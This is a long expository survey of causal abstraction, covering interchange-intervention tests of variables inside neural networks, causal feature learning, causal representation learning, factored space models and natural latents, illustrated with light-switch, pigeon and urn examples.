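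Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, use the failures to improve the algorithm. They link two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked. In one experiment, a network had to work out "(A and B) or C", where A, B and C are each true half the time. One part of its state seemed to hold the final answer, with an accuracy of about 0.78. There were two groups of inputs, one in which "A and B" was always false and one in which it was always true. Swaps worked within each group but often failed between them.

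This suggests that the part of the state holds only C. If so, a swap goes wrong only when C is false in the copied run and the two runs differ on "A and B". The chance is 1/2 × 3/8, or 3/16, so we'd expect an accuracy of 0.81, close to what Li and colleagues found. They added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable and repeated the procedure, which eventually recovered the whole formula.

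Li and colleagues group inputs by what happens under intervention, much as causal feature learning does, and cite it as a precedent. However, one can always find groups that fit. A group with a single input passes every test, because swapping a run with itself changes nothing. The size of the groups therefore matters as much as the accuracy, and it helps if a simple rule can assign new inputs to them. Li and colleagues check this by training a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to. The map still needs limits, because with an unrestricted map a single wrong algorithm could fit every input.

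### Which maps should we allow?

The most common limit is to allow only rotations. One reason is that each layer starts by taking weighted sums of the layer before, so if a variable is a weighted sum of units, the next layer can use it in one step. If only a lookup table could extract a variable, the rest of the network probably doesn't use it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), on how the language model Llama does arithmetic, still used rotations. *PLOT* (2026) describes the method as accurate but slow, because researchers may have to try many parts of a network.

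This argument is about what is likely, and it has exceptions. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks that store sequences of symbols in a way that no linear map can separate. As of 2025, they knew of no such case in a large language model with ordinary training. If any exist, a researcher who allows only rotations will miss them.

Rotations can also find variables that aren't there. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the false hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". Suppose a network has two units. The first records gender, as −1 for "the man" and 1 for "the woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The second controls the verb, producing "is" when it is negative and "are" when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so the second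 unit holds, say, −0.5 for each.

Rotating the state by 45 degrees makes one coordinate an equal mixture of the two units. Copying this coordinate from the woman's sentence into the man's raises both units by 1. The verb unit goes from −0.5 to 0.5, and the network outputs "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, though the network does not use gender to select the verb.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that a linear map can always create such a variable if one direction in the state separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output. A stricter version of the result holds for rotations. They found the false link between gender and verbs in a real language model by using a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two coordinates.

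They also found a more plausible false variable. In 27 + 64, adding 7 and 4 means carrying a one. Other researchers had proposed that Llama stores whether there is a one to carry, but rotations alone hadn't located this variable. With the small adjustment, copying the supposed variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, could change the answer from 91 to 81, as predicted. But deleting its two coordinates from the network's state lowered accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting two random coordinates left it at about 99.1%. This suggests that Llama hardly uses the supposed variable to add, though it isn't conclusive because networks can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

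Testing on held-out inputs doesn't catch this problem, because the false variables worked on those too. Deletion, an intervention that the swaps don't include, exposed the carry variable. So a limit on the maps has to be combined with a wide enough set of interventions.

Researchers had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a piece of information from a network's state. A powerful enough probe can learn the task itself, so we learn little about the network from its success. According to Sutter and colleagues, researchers proposed several ways of penalising complex probes but did not agree on a rule for choosing among them.

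Their own results give some support to rotations. As the largest Pythia model learned the task with the names, the best rotation's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start. They say they are inclined to think that the model stores the variable linearly, but can't turn this intuition into a formal argument. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right limit to differ between brains and artificial networks, and from task to task.

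## Are the variables found, or inherited from the low-level description?

Rotating a network's internal state changes only the description of the network. A researcher can test any method for building causal variables in the same way, by changing the description it takes as input, keeping the system fixed, and checking whether it produces the same variables. Ways to change the description include renaming the detailed states, recording them in finer detail, moving the line between cause and effect, and changing the list of allowed interventions.

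### Renaming the states

Suppose someone gives every image in a causal feature learning study a new code, and no two images share one. Let g(i) be the code for image i. Showing an animal the image with code g(i) is the same act as showing it image i, so

P(T | man(I′ = g(i))) = P(T | man(I = i))

where I′ is the image under its new code. The causal partition groups images by this probability, so two codes share a cell exactly when their images did. Chalupka and colleagues define the visual cause as any variable with one value per cell, so it doesn't matter what the cells are called either. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a similar but narrower result for exact transformations, which is that swapping the names of a model's variables always gives an exact transformation.

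Renaming the low-level states therefore never changes the causal partition, but it may stop an algorithm from estimating the partition correctly. Nobody can test every image, so the algorithm has to guess the effects of untested images from those of similar ones. Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt acknowledge in *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2016) that their algorithm works perfectly only if the probabilities vary smoothly across images and across responses. Shuffling the order of the neurons, as they did in their simulation, does no harm, because two similar recordings are still similar after the same shuffle. But an encoding that scattered similar images at random would make the same partition almost impossible to learn.

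### Dividing the state into variables

Many staircases have one light and two switches, and the light is on when the switches are in different positions. Let X1 be the upstairs switch and X2 the downstairs switch, each 0 for down and 1 for up, and let T be the light, 0 for off and 1 for on. Then T = X1 XOR X2, which is 1 when the switches differ and 0 when they match. We could also describe the switches by the variables P = X1 XOR X2 and Q = X2.

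| X1 | X2 | P | Q | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | off |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | on |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | off |

Each row has a unique pair of values for P and Q, so P and Q only rename the four states. In both descriptions, the causal partition puts the first and last rows in one cell and the middle two in the other. A researcher using X1 and X2 would call the cells "same position" and "different positions", and one using P and Q would call them P = 0 and P = 1.

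Whether a coarse model is a constructive abstraction depends on the variables used in the detailed model. Take a coarse model with the variables P, Q and T, in which T = P and Q has no effect. If the detailed model also uses P, Q and T, the two models are identical, and the coarse model is trivially a constructive abstraction, with one micro-variable in each group. If the detailed model uses X1, X2 and T instead, the coarse model is not a constructive abstraction. P depends on both X1 and X2, and Q depends on X2, so the groups for P and Q would both have to include X2, but groups may not overlap.

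The interventions don't match either. Under Beckers and Halpern's translation rule, setting X2 becomes setting Q, and setting both switches becomes setting both P and Q. Setting X1 to 0 has no translation, because it leaves P and Q equal without fixing either. No intervention on the switches translates to setting P while leaving Q free. A person could do this by looking at the downstairs switch and putting the upstairs one in the opposite position, but that makes X1 depend on X2 instead of setting it to a constant.

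P can still be a macro-variable on its own. If we put both switches in one group and test only interventions on the whole group, the model with just P and T passes whichever description we start from. Causal feature learning always works this way. It treats the cause as one undivided state, so recoding the whole state cannot affect it. The starting description matters when a model has to contain several macro-variables, because which ones can coexist depends on how we divided the state into micro-variables.

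Lorenz and Tull describe constructive abstraction as "perhaps the paradigmatic" kind of causal abstraction, so this problem affects more than a marginal definition. A researcher could recode the state before looking for groups, but she would then need to limit which recodings are allowed, for the same reason as with lookup tables.

### Recording more detail

Suppose a pigeon pecks at 90% of red cards and 10% of green ones, whether they are dark or light. A researcher who photographs her cards in black and white sorts them into a dark pile and a light pile. To find out what a dark card does, she draws one from the dark pile and shows it to the pigeon. What she finds depends on the mixture of colours in each pile:

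| Red cards in the dark pile | Red cards in the light pile | Chance of pecking at a dark card | Chance of pecking at a light card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% | 25% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.9 | 0.1 |

With the first pair of piles, all the cards fall into one cell, and she concludes that nothing about a card affects pecking. With the other two, she concludes that dark cards cause pecking.

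If she switches to colour film, she has four kinds of card, and the causal partition separates red from green for all three pairs of piles. In the first row, the single cell splits in two. In the second row, the cards are regrouped, with dark red cards now in the same cell as light red ones, and brightness has no effect. In the third row, the two cells stay the same but get better names, though she had no way to know that "dark" would fail as soon as someone printed a dark green card.

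Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt recognize that the variables their method finds can depend on the low-level description. They say that anyone who applies the method has to assume that no micro-state lumps together finer states from different cells, and they call what happens when this assumption fails "an open question". In the pigeon example, the variables the experimenter finds depend partly on her choice of piles. A laboratory that used different piles would get different results, as happened with trials of total cholesterol.

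Recording extra detail that makes no difference should not change the variables. If the researcher also records how thick each card is, she has more states of the cause but the same two cells. Extra detail about the effect can change the cells, because the definition compares raw probabilities. Suppose the pigeon coos with probability 0.2 after a red card and 0.1 after a green one, and squawks with the same probabilities. Cooing and squawking then form one cell. If the researcher starts to note which way the pigeon faces while it coos, and it faces left half the time, each kind of coo has probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05. Squawking now gets its own cell, although she has learned nothing new about what the cards do. Comparing only the ratio between the probabilities would remove this problem, because the ratio is 2 to 1 for squawking and for both kinds of coo.

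### Moving the line between cause and effect

In causal feature learning, someone must also specify which measurements belong to the cause and which to the effect. For images, Chalupka and colleagues assume that the behaviour comes after the image and is not represented in it. These assumptions rule out the behaviour causing features of the image or counting as its own cause.

Experiments can reveal that a researcher has reversed cause and effect. Suppose a researcher treats photographs of a street as the cause and whether it rained an hour earlier as the effect. Wet streets predict rain, so the observational partition has several cells. But hosing down the street doesn't change whether it rained, so experiments would put all the photographs in one cell. Researchers with only observational data, like those who looked for El Niño, couldn't detect the mistake this way.

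When the measurements form a chain, the line between cause and effect can go in several places, and none of them is wrong. Suppose a red card makes a certain neuron in the pigeon's brain fire 90% of the time, a green card makes it fire 10% of the time, and the pigeon pecks whenever the neuron fires. If the cause consists of the card alone, the cells are red and green. If it consists of the card and the neuron, the experimenter sets both, and the pigeon still pecks whenever the neuron fires. The cells are then "firing" and "not firing", whatever the colour of the card.

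Exact transformations start from a detailed model that already has causal arrows, but someone still has to draw those arrows. Janzing and Garrido Mejia use elementary actions to define causal direction between abstract variables. In their definition, X causes Y if every elementary action either changes X and preserves the relation between X and Y, or leaves X unchanged and changes the relation.

Janzing and Garrido Mejia illustrate this with an urn of red and blue balls. A player may swap a ball of one color for the other, or add or remove a red ball. Swaps change both counts but not the total, while adding or removing a red ball changes the red count and the total but not the blue count. The number of blue balls therefore causes the number of red ones. If the player could add and remove blue balls instead, the direction would be reversed, although the swaps would be the same. Janzing and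 Garrido Mejia admit that it may be worrying for the meaning of one action to depend on which others are available, but they see no way around this when nobody can inspect the mechanism.

Their other example, a ball track, gives the researcher much less freedom. A child releases a ball somewhere on a slope, and two light barriers measure its speed at the bottom. An older child tends to start the ball higher, which changes the starting positions but not the relation between position and speed. Moving the light barriers changes that relation but leaves the starting positions alone. To change the spread of speeds without changing what each speed implies about the starting position, someone would have to change both the child's behaviour and the barriers, adjusting one to fit the other. It is hard to think of a sensible list of elementary actions under which speed would count as the cause of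 position.

### Changing the allowed interventions

Suppose the coarse model of the staircase contains only P and the light. The upstairs switch is up half the time, and the downstairs switch is up 90% of the time, independently. In the detailed model, the chance that the light is on depends on what someone does:

| Intervention | Chance that the light is on |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 |
| Set the downstairs switch to up | 0.5 |
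| Set the upstairs switch to up | 0.1 |
| Set both switches | 0 or 1 |

Setting both switches corresponds to setting P. The other three interventions leave both P and the light varying, so in the coarse model they can only correspond to doing nothing, which gives a single probability. The coarse model is an exact transformation if the allowed interventions are doing nothing, setting the downstairs switch and setting both. It is no longer exact if setting the upstairs switch alone is also allowed, because the single probability would then have to be both 0.1 and 0.5.

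The result also depends on how often people leave the downstairs switch up. If it were up exactly half the time, setting the upstairs switch would give 0.5 as well, and the model would be exact with all four kinds of intervention. The stricter definitions that compare individual cases would still reject the model with these interventions, because moving either switch always changes the light. Beckers and Halpern describe the allowed interventions as those "we care about for some reason or other", such as those under our control.

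Causal feature learning avoids the list by assuming that the experimenter can set any state. When she can't, the partition covers only the states she can set. If someone glues the upstairs switch in the down position, the remaining two states differ in both P and X2. "The switches differ" and "the downstairs switch is up" then fit every experiment equally well, and their predictions differ only after someone frees the upstairs switch.

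### Is there a lowest level?

If there were a finest possible description that was itself a causal model, it would answer much of this, because a researcher could start from it and no further detail could split her cells. Judea Pearl's framework comes close to implying that one exists, because it assumes that any probabilistic causal model becomes deterministic once we add the right unobserved variables. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) argues that this assumption can fail even in a deterministic world.

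A small example shows why. Suppose a system has three indivisible states, 1, 2 and 3, and an effect Y that always equals the state. Let Z record only whether the system is in state 1. When it isn't, Y is 2 or 3 by chance, so the model with Z and Y is not deterministic. We could try to make it deterministic by adding a variable W that records whether the state is 2 or 3. But Beckers, like Pearl, requires every combination of values to make sense, so W must be able to take either value when the system is in state 1. That would split state 1 into two versions, but it is indivisible. W therefore doesn't represent anything real, nor would any other variable added to do its job.

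An obvious reply is to drop Z and record the full state. Beckers discusses a similar reply about pool balls. A cue ball strikes two others, which may roll into opposite pockets. If a model records only whether there was a collision, the two outcomes remain correlated given a collision, which violates the causal Markov condition. Recording the cue ball's exact momentum removes the problem. Beckers accepts this, but says the advice to choose variables wisely is useless without an independent standard for a wise choice. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) similarly argues that coarsening a detailed model can introduce hidden common causes where there were none, and that assuming otherwise is unreasonable in most settings.

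Beckers also doubts that every system has a deterministic SCM at its lowest level. There is little scientific evidence that causes always determine their effects. Many philosophers of science hold that fundamental physics contains no causation at all, and that causes appear only at larger scales. If so, the world could be deterministic and have a complete physical description that is not an SCM.

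Even where such a model exists, there may be no stable map from it to the variables people care about. Beckers's examples include "civil war", "inflation" and "being grateful", which can all be causes. Yet nobody has decided which arrangements of particles count as a civil war. He thinks the map is missing partly because nobody has made that decision and partly because of our ignorance, so more physics would not supply it. He prefers to take a probabilistic model at face value, at least when its users have no interest in the underlying details.

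Some methods depend more on the low-level description than others. Exact transformations and the stricter kinds of abstraction compare a coarse SCM with a detailed one, so they need an SCM to start from. Causal feature learning needs only a set of states and the probability of the effect when someone brings about each state, which need not be 0 or 1. The states must still be fine enough that no single state covers cases that differ as red and green cards do.

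### When are two models equivalent?

Without a lowest level to judge two models of a system against, we could still ask whether they agree about the variables they share. Beckers (2020) defines this kind of agreement in *Equivalent Causal Models*. He wants conclusions about the shared variables to stay the same however many others we discover or leave out.

For example, one model has E = 2 × C. Another has A = C, B = C and E = A + B. The second contains more variables and more paths, but Beckers counts them as equivalent with respect to C and E. He requires two kinds of agreement:

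- Structural: the same changes in some shared variables lead, through some chain of steps, to the same changes in others.
- Functional: the same settings of some shared variables are enough, through some chain of steps, to guarantee the same settings of others.

The philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern had proposed a weaker test, which requires the models to give the same result for every intervention on the variables they share. A simplified version of one of Beckers's examples shows the difference. A room has a main lamp and a backup lamp, and the backup comes on if someone has armed it and the main lamp is off. In a smaller model that leaves out the backup lamp, the room is lit when the main lamp is on or the backup is armed. The two models give the same result for every intervention on the main lamp and the arming switch, so they pass Halpern's test. But in the smaller model,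 arming the backup is enough by itself to light the room, whereas in the larger one it works only through the backup lamp, which stays off when the main lamp is on. Beckers therefore does not count the models as equivalent.

Beckers's definition doesn't reconcile the two descriptions of the staircase. X2 and Q always have the same value, but treating them as one shared variable would make the models contradict each other. Changing X2 while X1 stays fixed changes the light in the first model, but changing Q while P stays fixed doesn't change it in the second. The staircase needs a more general map between models, which Beckers leaves to future work.

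### Objective given the facts, or chosen with them?

On one reading of these results, causal variables are objective once the low-level facts are fixed. Chalupka and colleagues prove that their partitions of causes and effects are the coarsest that preserve the probability of every detailed effect under every detailed intervention. Finer partitions add no causal information, and any others lose some or make interventions ambiguous. Two researchers with the same states, the same line between cause and effect, and the same experimental results will therefore arrive at the same variables. Chalupka and colleagues also argue that whether a system has macro-level causes at all is an empirical question, since nobody can define such causes at will. On this view, the researcher with black-and-white film arrived at brightness instead of colour because she missed a fact about her cards, not by choice,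 and better film let her correct the mistake.

On the other reading, we have already made the choice when we fix the low-level facts. Somebody decided to describe the staircase by two switches, to treat the light as the effect, and to ignore the upstairs switch when nobody could reach it. Each decision changed which variables passed, and data gathered within one description would not have shown that another was better. The averages that Janzing and Garrido Mejia describe, whose causal direction depended on the experimenter, fit this reading well.

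Supporters of the two readings can agree about every calculation in this section but disagree about whether the low-level facts include how a state divides into parts that can change separately. For the staircase, it seems reasonable to say that they do. There are two physical switches on two walls, an electrician can trace the wires, and moving one switch leaves the other where it was. These facts favour X1 and X2 over P and Q without appealing to what the researcher wants.

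Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept that inspecting the hardware can settle such questions for many devices, but doubt that inspection helps with a variable like gross national product. An economy has no hardware to inspect, and many different policies raise its output. An economist who asks how output affects employment first has to say which of those policies directly change only output, and two economists can disagree about this even if both have the national accounts right.

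## Can the dependence on a starting description be removed?

If a method could work out the variables, the economist would not have to say which policies directly change only output. Several recent proposals try to do without a list of variables. They start from raw data gathered under different interventions, a way of factoring the possible outcomes, a division of the system into two parts, or a list of actions.

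### Recovering hidden variables

Causal representation learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to recover causal variables from raw data such as images. It assumes that an unknown mixing function f produced the data X from a few hidden variables, V1 to Vn, so that X = f(V1, …, Vn). For example, if an infrared camera films the water coming out of many taps, the hidden variables could be the flows of hot and cold water, and every picture depends on both.

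A single set of pictures can't reveal these variables. Suppose V1 = U1 and V2 = V1 + U2, where U1 and U2 are independent noise. The same pictures could come from hidden variables U1 and U2, neither of which affects the other, because the addition can be part of the unknown function f.

Interventions can distinguish between descriptions that otherwise fit equally well. A perfect intervention removes the influence of a variable's causes, though the variable may still vary at random. Suppose a researcher has two data sets for every hidden variable, each gathered under a different perfect intervention on that variable alone. She knows which data sets form a pair, but not which variable each pair concerns. Von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that every model that fits all the data sets and meets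 their assumptions then has the same hidden variables and graph as the true model, up to reordering and rescaling.

*A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) writes this condition as

Zj = ψj(Vπ(j))

where Zj is a recovered variable, π shuffles the order, and each ψj is an invertible function of a single variable. The researcher might get the cold flow first and the hot flow second, or the logarithm of each flow, but she can't get their sum and difference. More experiments would not remove these last ambiguities. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that any intervention on the true variables has a counterpart on the reordered and rescaled ones, which changes equally many variables and produces the same pictures. They also show that one measure of how strongly a variable influences another, based on information theory, has the same value in every equivalent solution.

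The proof compares pairs of data sets. Suppose that V1 is normal with variance 1 in both, with mean 0 in the first and mean 1 in the second. For any picture, divide its probability density in the second data set by its density in the first. The mixing function f is the same in both and cancels out, as does everything about the other variables. This leaves the ratio of the two densities of V1, whose logarithm is V1 − 1/2. The researcher can therefore calculate V1 from how much more common each picture is in one data set than in the other, without learning f.

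### Which interventions?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues assume that the researcher knows the number of hidden variables, that faithfulness holds, and that f is smooth and invertible, so each picture determines all the hidden variables. Black-and-white photographs of red and green cards would violate invertibility. The interventions also have to be perfect, because if an experimenter replaced only the noise U2 and left the influence of V1 on V2 in place, the data would still fit the description with U1 and U2.

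The most important assumption here is that each intervention changes exactly one true variable. Suppose the data come from taps with two handles, and each pair of data sets differs in how people set one handle. The method then returns the hot flow and the cold flow. If the taps instead have a single lever, and each pair differs in either the total flow or the proportion of hot water, the method returns those two variables. Both answers are correct under the theorem, because the true variables are whichever ones the interventions change one at a time. Von Kügelgen and colleagues themselves say that causal variables are distinguished by having interventions defined on them.

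The variables no longer depend on how someone encodes the raw data. If another camera recorded the same scenes in a different format, the change of format would become part of f, and the method would return the same variables. The variables still depend on the interventions, though a researcher can partly test this dependence. With one pair of data sets for the hot handle, one for the cold handle and one for the lever's total flow, the ratios would give three different variables in a system that can have only two. The researcher would learn that no description makes every intervention a change to a single variable.

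### Can the theorems ask for less?

Biologists can often only weaken a gene's activity, for example by RNA interference, without removing the influence of the genes that regulate it. They may also affect several genes at once without knowing which. To cover such cases, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow interventions to be soft, to change several variables together, and to have unknown targets in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*. They also point out that knowing which single-variable interventions share a target, as in the pairs above, amounts to knowing the targets, apart from the variables' names.

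In return, they restrict the equations of the hidden variables. In the simplest version, each variable is a function of its causes plus normal noise. Suppose V2 = g(V1) + noise, where the noise has variance σ². The logarithm of the joint density then contains the term −(V2 − g(V1))²/2σ². This term is a parabola in V2, so its curvature in V2 is constant. Its curvature in V1 varies unless g is a straight line, so when g is not a straight line, the constant curvature identifies V2 as the effect.

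The method needs many data sets that differ in sufficiently varied ways, at least eight for two variables joined by an arrow. It recovers the whole graph, but a recovered variable can be mixed with some of its causes, namely those that also directly cause all of its effects. V2 has no effects in this example, so the method may recover a mixture of V2 and V1 instead of V2 alone.

All these theorems assume that the researcher knows the exact distribution of the data, which would take infinitely many pictures. *Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) gives guarantees for finite samples when the mixing is linear, and the number of data sets needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), when both the mixing and the causal relations are linear, one perfect intervention per variable is enough, and in the worst case necessary.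 Lee and colleagues need fewer because they let each intervention change several variables at once.

| Result | Mixing | Interventions | What the researcher recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible function | Perfect, on one variable each, in known pairs | The graph and each variable, up to reordering and rescaling |
| Ng and colleagues | Any smooth, invertible function | Soft or perfect, on one or more variables | The graph, and each variable possibly mixed with some of its causes |
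| Lee and colleagues | Linear | On several variables at once | The graph, the variables and the targets, from finite data |

Soft interventions generally identify causal variables less precisely than perfect ones. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) reports that, with linear mixing and unknown intervention targets, perfect interventions on several variables at once identify each variable up to order and scale, but soft ones leave it mixed with its direct and indirect causes.

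Once interventions can change several variables at once, another assumption is needed to distinguish hot and cold flow from total and proportion. Ng and colleagues assume that the same graph, with independent noise, holds in every data set. If each household sets the two handles independently, hot and cold flow are independent in every household, while the total and the proportion generally are not. But if some households adjusted the cold handle to suit the hot one, hot and cold flow would no longer be independent there. So this assumption picks out the variables whose graph stays the same under every intervention, rather than those that interventions change one at a time.

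### An order for wholes and parts

Causal graphs are poorly suited to variables that are functions of other variables. In the room with two light bulbs and a window, let N be the number of lit bulbs and L whether the room is light. Once we know N, we learn nothing more about L from the state of the bulbs, and once we know the state of both bulbs, we learn nothing more about L from N. If a graph satisfied both the causal Markov condition and faithfulness, these two facts would imply that neither the bulbs nor N has any connection with L. Since they are connected with L, no graph of these variables can satisfy both conditions.

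*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument about an average and the quantities it averages, and proposes replacing the graph with a factored space. A factored space arranges all possible outcomes in a grid, with one axis, called a factor, for each independent source of variation. The room has three factors (the first bulb, the second bulb and the window), which give eight outcomes. Any function of the outcome is a variable, and a variable's history is the smallest set of factors that determines its value.

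| Variable | History |
|---|---|
| First bulb | First bulb |
| N | First bulb, second bulb |
| L | First bulb, second bulb, window |

Two variables are structurally independent if their histories have no factor in common, as with N and the window. One variable comes before another in "structural time" if its history is part of the other's history, so the first bulb comes before N, and N comes before L. When Garrabrant and colleagues build a factored space from an ordinary causal graph, one of the graph's variables comes strictly before another exactly when the first is a direct or indirect cause of the second.

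Histories can grow when we learn something. Learning that the room is light rules out one of the eight outcomes, and the other seven no longer form a grid. Given this information, the histories of the first bulb and the window each include all three factors. The bulb and the window are no longer independent, since finding the bulb unlit makes it more likely that light is coming through the window.

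By the main theorem, two variables are structurally independent given a third if and only if they are independent given it in every probability distribution that makes the factors independent. Structural independence is therefore never a coincidence of particular probability values. But structural time does not distinguish the first bulb being a part of N from N being a cause of L.

### Who chooses the factors?

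In the staircase example with one light and two switches, P again records whether the switches differ. Any two of the three variables (upstairs switch, downstairs switch and P) arrange the four possible states in a two-by-two grid, and the third variable then comes after both. As before, the switches are independent and the downstairs one is up 90% of the time.

| Factors | Variable that comes last | Independent factors if the upstairs switch is up 50% of the time? | If it is up 60% of the time? |
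|---|---|---|---|
| Upstairs, downstairs | P | Yes | Yes |
| Downstairs, P | Upstairs | Yes | No |
| Upstairs, P | Downstairs | No | No |

At 50%, the data fit both an order in which the upstairs switch comes before P and the reverse. At 60%, only the grid with the two switches still fits.

But a model may have more factors than the observed states need. Three factors can reproduce the same data at 60%. The first decides whether the switches differ, which happens 42% of the time. The second sets the downstairs switch if they match (up 93% of the time), and the third sets it if they differ (up 86%). In this model, P comes before both switches.

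We would probably reject the three-factor model because the switches are independent in the data but not structurally independent in the model. Their independence would be a coincidence that depends on the exact values of the three percentages. But rejecting the model for that reason assumes faithfulness in a new form. Garrabrant and colleagues note that any distribution also has a trivial model with a single factor, in which all variables that can vary have the same history, and that it may have many other models. The theorem doesn't choose the factors, but once someone has chosen them, every variable has a place in the order, including averages and counts that nobody had thought of.

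### Variables that different observers can translate

People may describe the same system with different hidden variables, or latents, and still want to understand one another. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when one observer can be sure that her latent is a function of another observer's. The other observer could be a person from a different culture, a scientist with a later theory or an AI system. In their setup, two observers, Alice and Bob, agree on the probabilities of two observable parts of the world, X1 and X2, and each uses a latent that explains all the dependence between the parts.

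A latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given the latent, X1 and X2 are independent.
- Redundancy: X1 alone determines the latent, and so does X2 alone.

For example, the temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets these conditions when X1 and X2 are the detailed states of two well-separated chunks of the gas. Measuring either chunk gives a good estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, measuring the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no further information about those in the other.

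The theorem says Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of X1 and also of X2. Since X1 and X2 are independent given Bob's latent, a quantity that is a function of each can't vary once his latent is known, so Bob's latent determines Alice's. For the other direction, X1 itself meets the mediation condition, because nothing about X1 remains uncertain once we know it. The same is true of X2. Bob could therefore use either one as his latent, so Alice's must be a function of X1 and also of X2.

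So any two natural latents for the same parts determine each other. The results also hold approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, the second batch of flips leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority side in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that side.

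Wentworth and Lorell state that Alice and Bob have to agree on how to divide the observations into X1 and X2. This choice can change the answer completely. Suppose a house has two accurate thermometers in the kitchen and two in the garden. The kitchen and garden temperatures are correlated, but neither determines the other.

| X1 | X2 | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| One kitchen and one garden thermometer | The other two thermometers | Both temperatures |
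| One kitchen thermometer | The other three thermometers | The kitchen temperature |
| Both kitchen thermometers | Both garden thermometers | None |

The division into parts also affects how useful the approximate version is. For 1,000 rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell's error bound is weak if each roll is a separate part, because the bound grows with the number of parts. Dividing the rolls into two parts of 500 should give a much tighter bound.

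Alice and Bob need to agree on only a little, since they can disagree about everything else they observe. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, which often gives an obvious way to divide a system, though the mathematics doesn't require this separation. The conditions for a natural latent concern only what the observers expect to see, not what would happen if someone intervened. Holding a match under one of two kitchen thermometers raises its reading but not the other's, and this doesn't follow from the conditions.

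### Starting from actions

Janzing and Garrido Mejia define causal direction by a set of elementary actions, so they start with interventions. In the probabilistic version of their definition, X causes Y only if each action changes either the distribution of X or the distribution of Y given X, but not both.

They prove that these actions can't normally support both directions. Suppose X and Y have the same finite number of values, every combination is possible, and the table of their joint probabilities is an invertible matrix. Then any action that changes the distribution of X but not the distribution of Y given X must change both the distribution of Y and the distribution of X given Y. Such an action is therefore not of either kind for the claim that Y causes X.

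The causal direction can still depend on circumstances. Suppose ten rabbits have plenty of food and eat 100 grams each. Adding a rabbit raises the total eaten but not the amount per rabbit, while giving the rabbits an appetizer raises both and keeps the total at ten times the amount per rabbit. So the amount per rabbit causes the total. If food is short, adding a rabbit lowers the amount per rabbit but doesn't change the total, while supplying more food raises both, so the total causes the amount per rabbit.

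Causal direction can also differ from the order of events. At a cigarette machine, a customer pays before getting a packet. But persuading some smokers not to buy lowers both the number of packets sold that day and the money taken, while a slight change in price affects only the money. In the daily totals, the number of packets sold therefore causes the money taken.

In an urn with balls of three colors, the direction of every causal arrow depends on which actions are allowed. Suppose a player may exchange red balls for white ones and white balls for blue ones, in either direction, and may add or remove red balls. Under the definition, the number of blue balls then causes the number of white balls, and both cause the number of red balls. As in the two-color urn, every arrow reverses if the player may add and remove blue balls instead of red ones. Janzing and Garrido Mejia accept that this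 conflicts with the idea that each mechanism is an independent part of nature.

The urn also violates faithfulness. When the player exchanges a white ball for a blue one, the number of red balls stays the same. In the graph, blue influences red both directly and through white, and the rules of the game make the two influences cancel exactly. The theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues would not cover this system.

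If independent coin flips decide which actions the player takes, the resulting data satisfy the causal Markov condition for the graph that the actions define. LiNGAM, a standard discovery method that relies on non-Gaussian noise, would find the same graph. So the definition agrees with ordinary causal discovery once someone has supplied the actions. Janzing and Garrido Mejia think that some actions are obviously more elementary than others, as with the ball track, but they leave open where a general measure of an action's complexity would come from.

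### When can a claim about interventions be false?

Suppose an experiment contradicts the claim that "raising total cholesterol by one unit raises the risk score by half a unit". A defender of the claim can always reply, as Sofia replied to Omar, that the experiment changed something else too. To rule out this reply, Jørgensen and colleagues examine stricter rules about which actions count as an intervention.

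One rule allows only perfect interventions. Suppose LDL and HDL are independent and normal with variance 1, and heart disease is a score equal to 2 × LDL − HDL + noise. In passively collected data, the average score rises by 0.5 for each unit of total cholesterol, so a model that contains only the total predicts that a drug that raises the average total by 1 will raise the average score by 0.5. But if the drug raises the total by raising only LDL, the average score rises by 2.

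Under this rule, no one can defend the model by saying that the drug also changed how the score depends on the total, because that would be an imperfect intervention on the score. The model is therefore false, and the researchers can conclude this without knowing that HDL and LDL exist. But the rule can also reject a useful model if even one available action affects two variables at once and is perfect for only one of them.

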